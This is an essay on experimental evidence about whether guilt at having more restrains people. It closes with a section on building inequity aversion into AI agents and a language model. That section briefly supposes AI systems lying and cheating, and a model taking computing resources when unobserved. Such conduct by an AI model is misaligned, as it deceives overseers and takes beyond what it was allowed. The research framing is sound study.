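Suppose generosity would cost a woman $1 and has an even chance of helping another person, whose gain she values at 60 cents. Her self-image is worth 50 cents to her if she finds out whether it would help and then does the right thing, 35 cents if she doesn't find out, and nothing if she knowingly takes the dollar at the other person's expense. If she learns that generosity would help, she is generous, because 60 − 100 + 50 leaves her 10 cents better off than taking the dollar. If she learns that it wouldn't, she takes the dollar and her self-image is worth 50 cents. Finding out is therefore worth 30 cents on average, the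 midpoint of 10 and 50, while not finding out is worth 35. She would pay up to five cents to avoid finding out, even though she would be generous if somebody told her it would help.

Grossman and van der Weele tested the model in two experiments. In Santa Barbara, 54 per cent of dictators stayed ignorant when they could look before choosing. In another group, where dictators could look only after stating what they would do in each case, 26 per cent stayed ignorant. Dictators who wanted the information to make a better choice should have looked more often beforehand, whereas those avoiding an uncomfortable choice had no reason to stay ignorant once they had made it. In Frankfurt, some dictators paid 50 cents to remain ignorant. The published version, *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017), describes such ignorance as an excuse that obscures what a selfish act would reveal.

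Self-image probably explains only a minority of wilful ignorance, however. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) ran four studies with 4,626 people and added a version in which participants divided money between two others and received nothing themselves. These participants didn't need an excuse, because they could look at the information and do whatever seemed right without losing money. Many still didn't look. By comparing the two versions, Exley and Kessler estimated that concern for one's image accounted for at most 19 to 34 per cent of the avoidance. Laziness, inattention, confusion and reluctance to weigh one person's interests against another's could explain the rest.

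If 40 per cent of people avoid information, as in the meta-analysis, some 8 to 14 people in a hundred would do so to protect their image. Inattentive people still take the larger sum, so they are no more restrained in practice. But they should be easier to correct, because telling them the facts may be enough, while someone looking for an excuse is likely to find another.

### Paying not to be asked

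Some people give up money to avoid feeling obliged to share. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked dictators to divide $10 with another student. Before telling the recipients anything, the researchers offered each dictator $9 to drop the game. The recipient would then get nothing and never hear about the game.

Twenty of the 61 dictators took the $9 and left, and 17 of those 20 had just decided to give something away. A dictator who cared only about how much each person ended up with had no reason to leave. A selfish one could have kept all $10, and a generous one could have kept $9 and given the other dollar away.

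Guilt aversion, the wish not to give someone less than one thinks they expect, explains the choice better. If a dictator thinks the recipient expects $5, keeping all $10 is worth 10 − 5γ to her, where γ is her sensitivity to guilt. Leaving is worth 9, because a recipient who has never heard of the game expects nothing. She prefers leaving to keeping the $10 if γ is above 0.2, and she prefers leaving to giving $5 at any γ.

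In a second version, recipients would never learn about the game even if the dictator played it, and any gift came with a note thanking them for their time, as if it were part of their pay. Only one of 24 dictators took the $9 to leave. This counts against self-image as the main reason for leaving, because a dictator who played could discover her own selfishness in either version. The people who left in the first version seem to have been avoiding the recipient's expectations. Thirteen of the 24 gave something although the recipient would not know where it came from, so some dictators gave even when no one expected a gift.

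Dana and colleagues compare the exit option to the ring of Gyges, which makes a shepherd invisible in a story Plato tells. In an ordinary dictator game, the dictator is anonymous and can't be punished, but the recipient still knows that somebody had money to share. The exit option lets the dictator keep the recipient from knowing about the money at all.

Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2006), in *Sorting, Prices, and Social Preferences*, found that when dictators could leave the game with the full amount, the number who shared fell by half. They call people who share in the game but would rather not play it "reluctant sharers". Paying people extra to play brought more of them back, but those who had shared the most needed the largest payments. When playing cost money, few people entered, and those who did shared generously. They also cite an experiment by Tomas Broberg, Tore Ellingsen and Magnus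 Johannesson in which about two-thirds of participants would accept less than the full sum to leave the game.

Someone who sees people share in a situation they can't leave will therefore overestimate how much those people would share if they could choose their situations. The same pattern occurs outside the laboratory. Lazear and colleagues describe research on door-to-door fundraising in which many people who would have given at the door preferred to avoid the fundraiser and give nothing.

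### When taking is possible

In an ordinary dictator game, the worst a dictator can do is give nothing. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, studied nearly 200 dictators and let some of them take money from the other player as well as give it. Far fewer dictators gave anything when they could also take. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017) reports that Nicholas Bardsley found much the same in experiments published in 2008. The effect doesn't depend on confusion over who owns the money. In a later experiment that made ownership explicit, the share of dictators who gave something still fell from about 75 per cent to about 35 per cent when they could also take.

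This is hard to reconcile with a fixed dislike of being ahead. A dictator who gives $2 has shown that she prefers this to keeping everything. Taking a dollar from the other player would put her even further ahead, so if she dislikes the gap, she should like that option less than keeping everything and should still give $2.

People may instead judge themselves against the worst thing they could have done. Giving nothing feels greedy when it is the worst option, but it may feel decent enough when they could have taken all the other player's money. Or the new option may suggest to participants that the experimenter considers taking acceptable. On either explanation, what counts as fair behaviour depends on the options available. If people do judge themselves against the worst option, someone with many ways to exploit others could feel she had shown restraint merely because she hadn't used them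 all.

List also found that when people could take as well as give, they generally still held back from the most selfish option, though less of this restraint came as giving.

### Larger sums

The Fehr–Schmidt formula implies that the size of the stakes doesn't matter. If every sum is a thousand times larger, the money and the discomfort both grow a thousandfold, so a person who shares $10 equally would also share $10,000 equally.

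Self-image is different, because its value may not grow with the amount of money. The woman in the earlier example gives up a dollar when she knows the facts because the other person's gain is worth 60 cents to her and her self-image another 50. If the cost is $100, the other person's gain is worth $60 to her and her self-image is still worth 50 cents, the total is only $60.50, so she keeps the money. Her self-image may become more valuable, since taking $100 from somebody probably feels worse than taking $1. The lost wallets in the previous section suggest this, because people returned them more often when the wallets held more money, up to about $94. There is little evidence on whether this continues at much larger sums.

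Fehr and Charness report that people have sacrificed money for others at stakes of up to $10,000. A 2019 meta-analysis by Andrea Larney, Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay found that larger stakes made little difference to ultimatum offers and slightly reduced the proportion that dictators gave. Most of the experiments it covers involved far less than $10,000.

In the experiment with the largest sums, published by Ryan Dwyer and colleagues in 2023, two wealthy donors gave $10,000 each to 200 people in seven countries. On average, recipients spent more than $6,400 on purchases that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity. Half of them had to post their spending on Twitter and half had to keep it private, and the two groups were about equally generous. This is the best sign that generosity survives at high stakes, but the experiment did not test whether people would give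 up an advantage over a rival or a stranger. The money was a gift that recipients had just received, they could use it to help people close to them, and they had to report their spending to the researchers.

Some experiments offer large sums but only a small chance of receiving them. Spiekermann describes one by Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner in which 701 readers of a German newspaper said how they would divide €1,000 and €3,000. When the recipient would not know which sum the dictator had, 7.6 per cent gave exactly €500 out of €3,000, which would look like an equal split of the smaller sum, compared with 2.6 per cent when the recipient would know. About 85 per cent said they would give more than €500 of the €3,000 even when the recipient would not know the sum. But Ockenfels and Werner paid only one pair, so each reader had about a one in 700 chance of being the dictator whose decision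 counted, and promising €1,500 to a stranger cost about €2 on average.

High stakes also weaken the restraint that other people impose. Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran ultimatum games in villages in north-east India with sums worth up to about 1,600 hours' wages. At the highest stakes, responders almost stopped refusing low offers, because punishing a stingy proposer cost them so much. If people can't afford to refuse, a proposer has less to fear, and any fairness depends more on her own motives.

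A fortune is far larger than any stake in these experiments. Ten thousand dollars is a hundredth of a million and a hundred-thousandth of a billion. Control of a company or a government also differs in kind, because a person can't simply hand half of it to a stranger, and holding it makes further gains easier. No experiment has offered anyone such a prize, so any claim about how guilt would affect the choice to take it is an extrapolation.

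### Money that people have earned

In most of the experiments described so far, dictators had done nothing to deserve the money. Todd Cherry, Jason Shogren and Peter Frykblom made dictators earn it by answering quiz questions. When dictators had earned $40, the larger of two possible sums, and chose under double-blind conditions, 97 per cent kept all of it, a result that *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* calls "astounding". When dictators in the same study were given the money instead, most shared some of it, but the researchers could see their choices, so secrecy may explain part of the difference.

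The difference means that guilt depends on what a person believes she has earned, and that belief is easy to distort. It doesn't show that earning money makes people selfish. Under Adams's theory of equity, which compares what people get with what they put in, someone who has done more of the work may fairly keep more.

In an experiment that Spiekermann describes, James Konow (2000) had paired students stuff ten letters each into envelopes. He credited the future dictators with 55 to 75 cents a letter and their partners with 25 to 45 cents, and told them that the difference was arbitrary. Each pair's credits totaled $10. At rates of 75 and 25 cents, for example, the dictator was credited with $7.50 and her partner with $2.50 for the same work.

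Dictators kept 59 per cent of the money on average. Konow then asked them to divide another pair's earnings, from which they would get nothing. The two strangers had the same unequal rates as the dictator and her partner, and the dictators gave more to the one with the higher rate. People who had never divided money for themselves split the strangers' earnings equally. Some dictators had apparently persuaded themselves that a higher rate made a person more deserving, and then applied that principle to the strangers. After setting aside dictators whose choices didn't fit the theory, Konow found this bias in 39 per cent of the rest. Spiekermann notes that dictators may instead have sided with the stranger who resembled them.

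People can also persuade themselves that others agree with them. Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez ran an ultimatum game in which proposers could offer $5 each, keep $8 and give $2, or let a coin toss decide between the two. The toss favours the proposer, who gets $6.50 on average. Proposers and responders could see the same rules and disagreed mainly about the toss, which 81 per cent of proposers called fair, compared with 51 per cent of responders. Proposers guessed that 76 per cent of responders would approve of it.

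### What counts as luck

Even people with nothing to gain disagree about what makes an advantage earned. In a 2007 experiment by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues, Norwegian students chose how much money to invest and received a high or low rate of return at random. Each then proposed how to divide a pair's combined earnings. From these proposals, Cappelen's team estimated that roughly four in ten students thought everyone should get the same. Nearly as many thought people should benefit from investing more but not from a lucky rate of return. Fewer than one in five thought people were entitled to whatever their investment had produced, luck included.

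The students in that last group would see no reason to feel guilty about a lead that came purely from a high rate of return. They might feel guilt as strongly as anyone, but about other things, such as taking what someone else's investment had earned.

Fehr and Charness note large cultural differences in how luck affects people's views of fairness. In a recent experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, Ingvild Almås, Cappelen and colleagues asked participants whether to redistribute money between two workers. Across the world, the source of the inequality, luck or performance, affected people's choices much more than the cost of redistributing. The main disagreement was over luck, which people in some countries accepted as a fair reason for having more. The view that performance justifies inequality but luck doesn't was most common in the West.

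Those participants were dividing other people's money, so their answers show what they consider fair but not what they would give up. Konow's results suggest that people shift their view of what is fair in their own favor when their own money is involved.

### How a lucky lead comes to feel earned

Suppose a town draws lots for two market stalls. Ann gets the one by the station and earns $90,000 in a year, while Ben works the same hours on a side street and earns $30,000. One way to include merit in the Fehr–Schmidt formula is to apply the guilt coefficient only to the part of the lead that Ann thinks she hasn't earned. When she is ahead, her satisfaction is

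U = x − β · max(x − y − d, 0),

where x is what she has, y is what Ben has, and d is the lead she believes she deserves.

Ann has a β of 0.6. If she thinks her lead came from the draw, d is zero, and she prefers to give Ben $30,000, which leaves them with $60,000 each. Then she thinks about how early she opens and how carefully she chooses her stock, and concludes that $40,000 of her lead is due to her own work. Now she feels guilty about only the other $20,000, and she gives Ben $10,000. If she decides that she has earned the whole $60,000, she feels no guilt and gives him nothing, even though her β is still 0.6.

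She doesn't have to lie to herself. She does open early and choose her stock with care. But she overlooks that Ben does too, and that the same effort earns three times as much by the station. After a few years she may even be the better trader, because she has served far more customers and learned from them. The lucky draw will then have given her real skill, which will make the draw look unimportant.

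Someone who wins control over others by outmanoeuvring her rivals has an even better argument, since she can point to a contest that her skill decided. Guilt about unearned advantage gives her no reason to stop, because she doesn't believe her advantage is unearned.

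## Whether it restrains people who hold rank and power

People who hold rank have more to give up than the children and students in most experiments. Many people also enjoy being above others, so any guilt they feel about it will restrain them only if it outweighs their wish to stay there.

### Paying to stay ahead

The psychologists Mark Sheskin, Paul Bloom and Karen Wynn found in 2014 that young children will accept less for themselves to have more than a peer. Each child divided valuable tokens with another child who would arrive later that day. In one choice, the child could give both of them eight tokens, or take seven and leave the other with none. The younger children tended to choose 7–0, according to Yale Daily News. Overall, 37 per cent of five- and six-year-olds chose the fair option over the one that put them furthest ahead, compared with 71.6 per cent of nine- and ten-year-olds.

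A child who picks 7–0 over 8–8 gives up a token to get ahead, so greed can't explain her choice. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, 8–8 is worth 8 to her and 7–0 is worth 7 − 7β, so her guilt coefficient (β) must be below −1/7, which means she enjoys having more than the other person.

The wish to be ahead may last longer between boys. Van Wingerden, Oberließen and Kalenscher (2024), in *Egalitarian preferences in young children depend on the genders*, analysed the choices of 279 children aged three to eight in Düsseldorf. Each child chose between one sticker each and several unequal splits, while the other child did a picture puzzle in the same room. When the other child was a boy, 77 per cent of boys took two stickers and left him none, compared with 61 per cent when the other child was a girl. Even when the unequal split gained them nothing, 52 per cent of boys chose to take one sticker and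 leave another boy none rather than have one each, and 42 per cent did so with a girl. Girls chose equality over being ahead more often than boys did.

Van Wingerden and colleagues conclude that boys of seven and eight are spiteful toward other boys, but the evidence is thin, because only 17 boys of that age were paired with another boy. A boy who takes 2–0 may just want the second sticker, which any β below 0.5 would explain. The choice between 1–0 and 1–1 is a better test of spite, and boys of all ages split almost evenly on it when paired with another boy, as they would if they didn't care what he got. The results are better evidence that boys feel little restraint toward other boys than that they enjoy depriving them.

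Adults sometimes seek an advantage too. *Common and distinct equity preferences in children and adults* cites research in which people who had received an unfair offer, 3 for themselves and 7 for the other person, could change it. Some raised their own share to make it 7–7. Others reversed it to 7–3, which gave them no more than 7–7 would have and left the other person with four less. They may have wanted revenge rather than an advantage.

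### Leaders who set their own pay

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues randomly appointed 162 students at a Swiss business school as leaders and gave each real power over the earnings of one or three anonymous followers in the same room. A leader started with 220 points and each follower with 190. The leader could keep this split, give up 10 points so that everyone had 210, or take 50 more points, reducing the followers' combined total by 60. Some leaders could also take 150 more, reducing it by 180.

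The table shows the estimated probability that a leader took points at the followers' expense.

| | Could take 50 | Could take 50 or 150 |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, and explain how with a simple model. If c is the discomfort of breaking a social norm, a leader's satisfaction is

U(x) = L + l · x − c(p) · max(x − n, 0).

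L is her starting pay, x is how much she takes, l is what she gains from each unit, and n is the most that people consider acceptable. They assume c falls as her power, p, rises, so a powerful leader minds breaking the norm less. But the experiment measured what leaders took, not how they felt about it.

Some of the increase could occur even if power didn't change anyone's feelings. Suppose a leader has a guilt coefficient of 0.5. If she takes 50 points from one follower, she ends up with 270 and he ends up with 130, which is worth 270 − 0.5 × 140 = 200 to her, so she prefers the equal split, worth 210. With three followers, each loses only 20 points and ends up with 170, so taking the points is worth 270 − 0.5 × 100 = 220, and she takes them. Her guilt coefficient hasn't changed, but the loss is spread over more people. This fits the formula's prediction that guilt restrains people less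 when they take from a group, although a leader who felt sorry for each follower separately might also find three small losses easier to impose than one large one.

The effect of the extra option is harder to explain in this way. A leader with one follower should take points if her β is below 0.43 when she can take 50, and below 0.44 when she can also take 150. That difference is too small to account for a rise from 39 to 59 per cent. Some leaders may have felt little worse about taking 150 points than about taking 50, and so taken the larger amount when they would have refused the smaller. Or the option to take 150 may have made taking 50 look moderate, just as people in List's experiment gave less once they could also take.

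### Breaking a rule they had endorsed

In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues asked all the students how a responsible leader should divide the points before appointing anyone. They then announced the results, so leaders knew what other people considered right. Eighty-one per cent said she should keep the default of 100 points for herself and 70 for her follower, 16 per cent said everyone should get 90, and 3 per cent said she should take more. Most students accepted that a leader could have somewhat more than her follower, although the word "default" may have encouraged that answer.

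The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions each, in three stages of five. After the first stage, 72 of them got two more followers, and after the second, the same 72 also got the option of taking 150 points. The rest kept one follower throughout. Among leaders who had said beforehand that a leader shouldn't take more, 19 per cent of those who gained power kept to this in all of the last ten decisions, compared with 47 per cent of those who didn't gain power. The estimated probability of taking points in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20 per cent in the first stage to 25 in the second and 39 in the third among leaders who gained power. It stayed at about 14 per cent among the others.

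Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about honesty took less at the start, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. Knowing the rule and agreeing with it did not restrain most of them either. The 13 leaders who gained power and never took extra points are the best evidence of internal restraint in this experiment. These leaders gave up real money even though their followers didn't know who they were. However, the researchers recorded every decision, and the announced results made clear what people expected.

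Leaders with high testosterone responded more strongly to power. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, a larger study that measured the hormone in hair, found no link between testosterone and the choices of 1,002 young adults in trust, ultimatum, dictator and public goods games. The study put no one in charge of a group, so it doesn't rule out an effect that appears only in people with power, but it is a reason to doubt that testosterone generally makes people selfish.

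### What powerful people notice

Power may also affect which inequalities people notice. Sawaoka, Hughes and Ambady (2015), in *Power Heightens Sensitivity to Unfairness Against the Self*, prompted some participants to feel powerful and others to feel powerless. Those who felt powerful were quicker to recognise unfair divisions in which they were the victims. The effect was specific to unfairness toward themselves. Sawaoka and colleagues attribute it to a sense of entitlement, because people who feel powerful more strongly expect fair treatment.

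If this is right, power makes people more alert to having less than they should, but not equally alert to having more. A manager might then immediately notice that a rival has a larger budget but overlook her own advantage over her staff. The guilt she would feel at having more can't restrain her if she never compares herself with them.

People who recognise unfairness quickly may still not act on it, however, and feeling powerful for a few minutes is different from holding office. Bendahan and colleagues criticise experiments that only ask people to imagine or remember having power, because participants may guess what the researchers expect. Someone who has real subordinates may also feel responsible for them, a feeling that a brief prompt could fail to produce.

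### The preferences of an elite

Real positions of power aren't assigned at random, so the people who hold them may have differed from others beforehand. In 2015 the economist Raymond Fisman and colleagues published a study of 208 students at Yale Law School, which has trained many American judges and politicians. They tested the students in 2007, 2010 and 2013 and compared them with other groups of Americans, according to *Economic Inequality*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession.

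The students played versions of the dictator game in which the cost of giving varied. This separates how much people care about others from whether they pursue equality when it is expensive. Someone who favours efficiency gives more when each dollar given up brings the other person several dollars, and less when it brings only a few cents. Someone who favours equality gives up more money when giving is expensive, because otherwise the other person would fall far behind.

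Yale students who favoured efficiency outnumbered those who favoured equality by four to one, according to Boston University. The ratio was about three to two among Berkeley undergraduates and roughly even among American adults. The Yale students were also less generous overall than the adults. The students who favoured equality were more likely to later work for non-profit organisations, so people who dislike inequality may be less likely to enter the careers that bring the most wealth.

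The difference between the elite and other Americans may not be reliable. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2025) reports that Heinrich Nax and colleagues failed to replicate it in 2021 and argued that it might have come from differences in how the researchers had tested each group.

Preuss and colleagues therefore used a procedure that others had used with ordinary Americans. They asked 271 business students at Cornell University to divide money between the two workers in each pair, one of whom had won $6 and the other nothing. The students had no money of their own at stake. When a coin flip had decided the winner, they left an average gap of about $2.60, compared with about $1.75 in four representative American samples. When the winner had done better at the task, the difference between the groups was much smaller, with the students leaving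 a gap of about $3.65 and the American samples about $3.40.

The students were thus unusual mainly in accepting inequality that came from luck. They also accepted more of it when the loser got only 50 cents of each dollar taken from the winner. Ordinary Americans had barely responded to such costs in earlier studies. Many of the Cornell students treated luck as a weaker claim to the money than performance, but still let the lucky worker keep more than the unlucky one.

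A future executive who thinks this way has less reason to feel guilty about her own good luck. But the students were dividing other people's money, so their choices don't show what they would give up themselves. Many of them were also likely to reach powerful positions but hadn't yet held them, so the study didn't measure how power would change them.

### Keeping one's place

People may object to a large gap and still want to preserve the order of who has more. In a 2017 study, Xie and colleagues asked people whether to move money from a richer person to a poorer one. Participants were more reluctant when the transfer would leave the poorer person with more than the richer one, even if it reduced the inequality between them. *Self-interest overrides rank-reversal aversion in resource distribution* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2024) reports that this reluctance appeared across cultures and social groups.

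A preference for keeping the existing order limits how much a dislike of inequality can change a hierarchy. Suppose a chief has 100 cattle and a neighbour has 20. If the chief gives away 35, he has 65 and the neighbour has 55, which removes most of the gap and keeps the chief on top. If he gives 45, he has 55 and the neighbour has 65, so the gap is the same size but reversed. Someone who cares only about the size of the gap should find the two results equally fair, but someone who respects the existing order would prefer the first.

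In the original experiment, people judged the ranks of strangers, but Kim and colleagues gave each of their 55 participants a place in the ranking. A participant always started second and could accept or reject a transfer that would make the other players' points more equal. Neither choice changed her own points, but the transfer could change her rank.

Participants rejected 35 per cent of transfers that would lower their own rank and 17 per cent of those that would not. They were more likely to reject transfers that reversed the other players' ranks, but only when their own rank stayed the same. This partly replicates the earlier finding, though the experiment was small.

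The Fehr–Schmidt formula can't explain why people care about their own rank. Suppose a participant has 5 points and the others have 10 and 4. A transfer that leaves the others with 8 and 6 drops her from second to third. Before the transfer, she is 5 points behind one player and 1 ahead of the other. Afterwards, she is behind by 3 and 1, a total of 4, and ahead of no one. The formula's penalties for being behind and for being ahead both shrink, so it predicts that she will accept. The same is true of any transfer that lowers her from second to third in this game. People who reject such a transfer must value their position for its own sake or dread coming last.

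Participants differed a great deal in their willingness to lose rank. One group of 15 rejected about three-quarters of the transfers that would lower their rank, while a group of 12 accepted nearly every transfer, including those that put them last. Those 12 gave up rank for the sake of equality, but their rank was only a place on a screen. It did not give them control over anybody, and losing it had no other consequences for them.

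### How foragers dealt with would-be dominators

Many peoples who hunt and gather in small, mobile bands have no chief who can give orders. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in the 1990s that they keep it that way deliberately. When a man boasted, bullied others or tried to command them, the band would criticise or ridicule him. If he persisted, people might ignore him, move away without him or, in extreme cases, kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the ordinary members together dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.

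All of these restraints are external. If discomfort at being above others were enough to stop everyone, bands would not have needed them, so Boehm's evidence suggests that a group cannot rely on the inner restraint of every member. It doesn't show that inner restraint is absent or even rare. One ambitious man in a band of thirty is enough to make enforcement necessary, and the other 29 might hold back without any threat.

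Some would-be leaders also had the group's consent. *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity* proposes that people grant a leader prestige in return for services to the group, the same kind of exchange that supports cooperation between two people. A hunter who gains standing by feeding others has earned it, so he has no unearned advantage to feel guilty about. Guilt would therefore not stop him from using his standing to ask for more.

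The main reply to the argument about enforcement is that enforcement may have changed human nature. Boehm later argued that groups that punished bullies for thousands of generations favoured people with a conscience, because those who restrained themselves avoided punishment. Suppose a man who doesn't bully has four children on average, while a bully has six if he gets away with it and two if the band turns on him. Bullies then have more children on average only if the band turns on them less than half of the time. If it does so more often, men who are reluctant to dominate others leave more descendants, and the reluctance spreads if it is heritable.

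This could explain how an inner restraint evolved, but not why it would hold back someone nobody can punish. In the example, a man who bullied only when the band was too weak to respond would do better than one who never bullied. Evolution would favour reluctance to bully in every situation only if people often misjudged when they were safe. Such mistakes are plausible in a small band, where a victim's relatives might take revenge years later. A ruler with an army is in a different situation, which arose too recently for much selection of this kind.

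History also suggests that guilt at having more does not strongly restrain everyone. Kings and slave-owners held power in many societies once their subjects could no longer easily leave or unite against them. Some may have felt uneasy about their position, but not enough to give it up. Many other people may have refused such power or never sought it, but historians have recorded far more about those who took it.

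### Goods without rank, and rank without goods

None of the experiments described here directly measures guilt over rank. Children who refuse a 4–1 split keep all their control over the other child. The Swiss leaders could take less money but could not give up their authority to decide. Participants in the ranking experiment could give up a place, but it carried no authority. This evidence therefore does not show whether people who dislike having more goods than others also dislike having control over other people.

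A person could easily feel guilty about having more money than others but not about having more power. A wealthy employer might pay generous wages because the income gap bothers her, while insisting on making every decision herself. Someone else might happily keep a fortune but hate giving orders. Generosity can even increase a person's control, when those who receive it come to depend on her.

An experiment could test guilt about rank separately from guilt about having more goods by paying two people the same amount for the same work. A coin flip would make one of them the boss, who could tell the other which tasks to do and when to take a break. The boss could then privately abolish the post, at a small cost to herself, so that both worked as they liked. If she did, the other worker would never learn that she had been the boss.

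Giving up the post would not by itself prove guilt, because many people dislike responsibility. A comparison group would need to hold the same post and make the same decisions, but have a computer program carry out their orders instead of a person. If people gave up control over a person more often than control over a program, something about being above someone else would be bothering them. The researchers could then increase the penalty for giving up the post, or the reward for keeping it, to measure how strong that discomfort is.

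## Artificial agents given an aversion to being ahead

Programmers can write an aversion to being ahead into an artificial agent, a program that chooses its own actions, whereas nobody can set how guilty a person feels about having more than others. Researchers have given agents this aversion in simple computer games. Others have estimated guilt coefficients for a language model from how it divides money.

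### Guilt and envy in two games

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained groups of five agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and gradually learns to repeat those that bring more reward. The agents moved around a grid and got a reward of 1 for each apple they collected. In a game called Cleanup, apples grew in a field only if some agents left it to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grew back faster when more of them were nearby, and a patch never recovered once the agents had stripped it bare. In both games, an agent could give up 1 point of reward to fine another 50.

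Agents that responded only to these rewards cooperated poorly in both games, so Hughes and colleagues added the Fehr–Schmidt penalties for being behind and ahead. Agents rarely collect apples at the same moment. If the penalties compared only current rewards, an agent would be ahead when it picked an apple and level again a step later. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals that fade with time. At step t, agent i's reward becomes

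uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − (α / (n − 1)) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − (β / (n − 1)) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0).

Here rᵢ(t) is the reward from apples and fines, n is the number of agents, and α and β are the envy and guilt coefficients. The running total, eᵢ(t), is

eᵢ(t) = γλ · eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t),

where γλ is the proportion of the old total that carries over to the next step. If it is 0.9, an apple counts as 1 at first, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on.

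The best results came from an envy coefficient of 5 and a guilt coefficient of 0.05. These coefficients are not on the same scale as those for people, whose average guilt coefficient is about 0.33, because an agent's penalty recurs at every step until its lead has faded. With a carry-over of 0.9, an agent that picks an apple and moves ahead of everyone else incurs a total penalty of 0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or half the apple's reward. With a carry-over of 0.95, the penalty equals the whole reward, so the agent gains nothing by picking the apple.

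| Game | The temptation | Effect of the guilt term | Effect of the envy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Collect apples while others clean | Large improvement when all five agents had it | No improvement |
| Harvest | Pick apples faster than they grow back | Small improvement when all five agents had it | Large improvement, even when only one agent had it |

In Cleanup, an agent could reduce its lead most quickly by clearing waste, because this produced apples for the others. When all five agents had the guilt term, two of them cleaned regularly and the group did well. Fines did not have this effect, because they don't make cleaning more attractive.

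Harvest is closer to the problem of someone taking too much, and there the guilt term helped only a little. Hughes and colleagues explain that an agent's lead depended on where the apples were, which changed quickly, so the guilt penalty was a poor guide to when the agent should hold back. The envy term worked because envious agents fined those that overpicked, so restraint in this game came mostly from other agents' fines. A single envious agent could keep the apples growing, although the group lost a great deal to fines.

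The guilt term also seems to have worked partly by making learning easier. An agent that leaves the cleaning to others gains immediately and suffers only later, when the apples run out, so it has trouble learning that its choice contributed to the shortage. The guilt penalty comes while the agent is still benefiting. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared.

A simpler game tested whether agents would give something up when they had nothing to gain later. Two agents were in separate rooms, and the one with all the apples could press a button to send those it had not yet collected to the other room. Agents with the guilt term pressed the button significantly more often than ordinary agents, although they could only lose apples by doing so. In another version, the agent with fewer apples could destroy the ones its partner had not yet collected. Agents with the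 envy term did this even though they gained nothing from it.

These agents have a built-in guilt penalty for being ahead, which applies whether or not another agent can see or punish them, whereas many people take more in private. But Hughes and colleagues call agents with this penalty "quite exploitable", because it leads to cooperation only when most of the group has it.

Their simplified mathematical argument suggests why. Suppose that in a large group a proportion p of the agents hold back and get c each, while the rest grab and get a larger amount, d, each. Grabbing is worth d − βp(d − c), which is less than c only if β is above 1/p. That threshold is about 1.1 if nine in ten agents hold back and 2 if half of them do. An agent among many grabbers is not far ahead of most of them, so the guilt term gives it little reason to stop.

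### Estimates for a language model

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had Gemma-7B, a small language model from Google, play the ultimatum game. The sums ranged from 2 to 10, and the model played each version 100 times. They estimated a guilt coefficient of 0.542 from its average offers and an envy coefficient of 0.454 from the lowest offers it usually accepted. They describe this as the reverse of the human pattern, in which envy is stronger than guilt.

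In Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, envy was larger than guilt in fewer than half of the cases, so the reversal is not especially unusual. The average human envy coefficient was almost the same as Gemma's. Gemma differs mainly in its guilt coefficient, which is well above the human average.

However, that figure is unreliable because offers close to half are consistent with a β of either 0.54 or 0.9, and they may reflect fear of a refusal instead of guilt. The envy coefficient, α, is also questionable because Corazzini and colleagues report that Gemma accepted practically any positive offer. A responder that accepts 1 out of 10 is 8 behind, so its α can be at most 1/8, or 0.125.

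Even if accurate, a guilt coefficient of 0.542 would not restrain an agent much. It is just high enough to stop the agent from taking a dollar from one person. Stopping it from taking a dollar from each of two people would require a coefficient above 0.67.

The choices are also doubtful evidence of a motive. A language model learns to predict text, and people have written a great deal about the ultimatum game and fair shares. Asked to divide 10, Gemma may answer 5 because that is the usual answer in such texts. It also loses no money by being generous, because it never receives any. Corazzini and colleagues trace Gemma's tendencies to human language. When they prompted the model to play as a woman called Kelly or a man called Joseph, estimated guilt was slightly higher and envy slightly lower for female proposers. The coefficients therefore partly describe the character in the prompt.

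The same model might behave differently if it managed a computer network and could take processing time from other programs. Even among people, Blanco and colleagues found that a guilt coefficient from one game poorly predicted the same person's behavior in another. Restraint would be better evidence of a motive if it appeared in tasks that don't resemble an economics experiment, where holding back makes the model's job harder and nothing suggests that anyone will check. Gemma-7B is also far less capable than today's leading models, so its coefficients are weak evidence about theirs.

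### Sympathy and approval

Designers might try to reproduce the feelings that make people fair instead of adding a penalty for being ahead. Steven Byrnes considers this in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) for "brain-like" artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that would learn and think much as a human brain does. Programmers would write its reward function, the code that scores what happens as good or bad. Byrnes assumes that the first such systems would lie and cheat with no concern for people. Human drives sometimes lead to compassion and honesty, so Byrnes asks which drives might be worth imitating.

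Byrnes's proposal centres on two kinds of reward. Sympathy reward makes it feel good to think that a friend is happy and bad to think that a friend is suffering. Approval reward is the same reaction when the friend is thinking about oneself, so it feels good to be liked and bad to be blamed. People can also feel approval reward by imagining how they would look to someone they admire, and Byrnes thinks pride and self-image develop from this. Byrnes would leave out the corresponding reactions to enemies, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights.

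Sympathy does not cover unearned advantage very well, because it depends on how other people feel, not on how much they have. If a child is content with one sweet, a sympathetic agent has no reason to give up its own four, let alone leave both of them with nothing. It would avoid taking something if the loss would make a person unhappy, but it could comfortably have far more than people who didn't know about its advantage or were used to having little.

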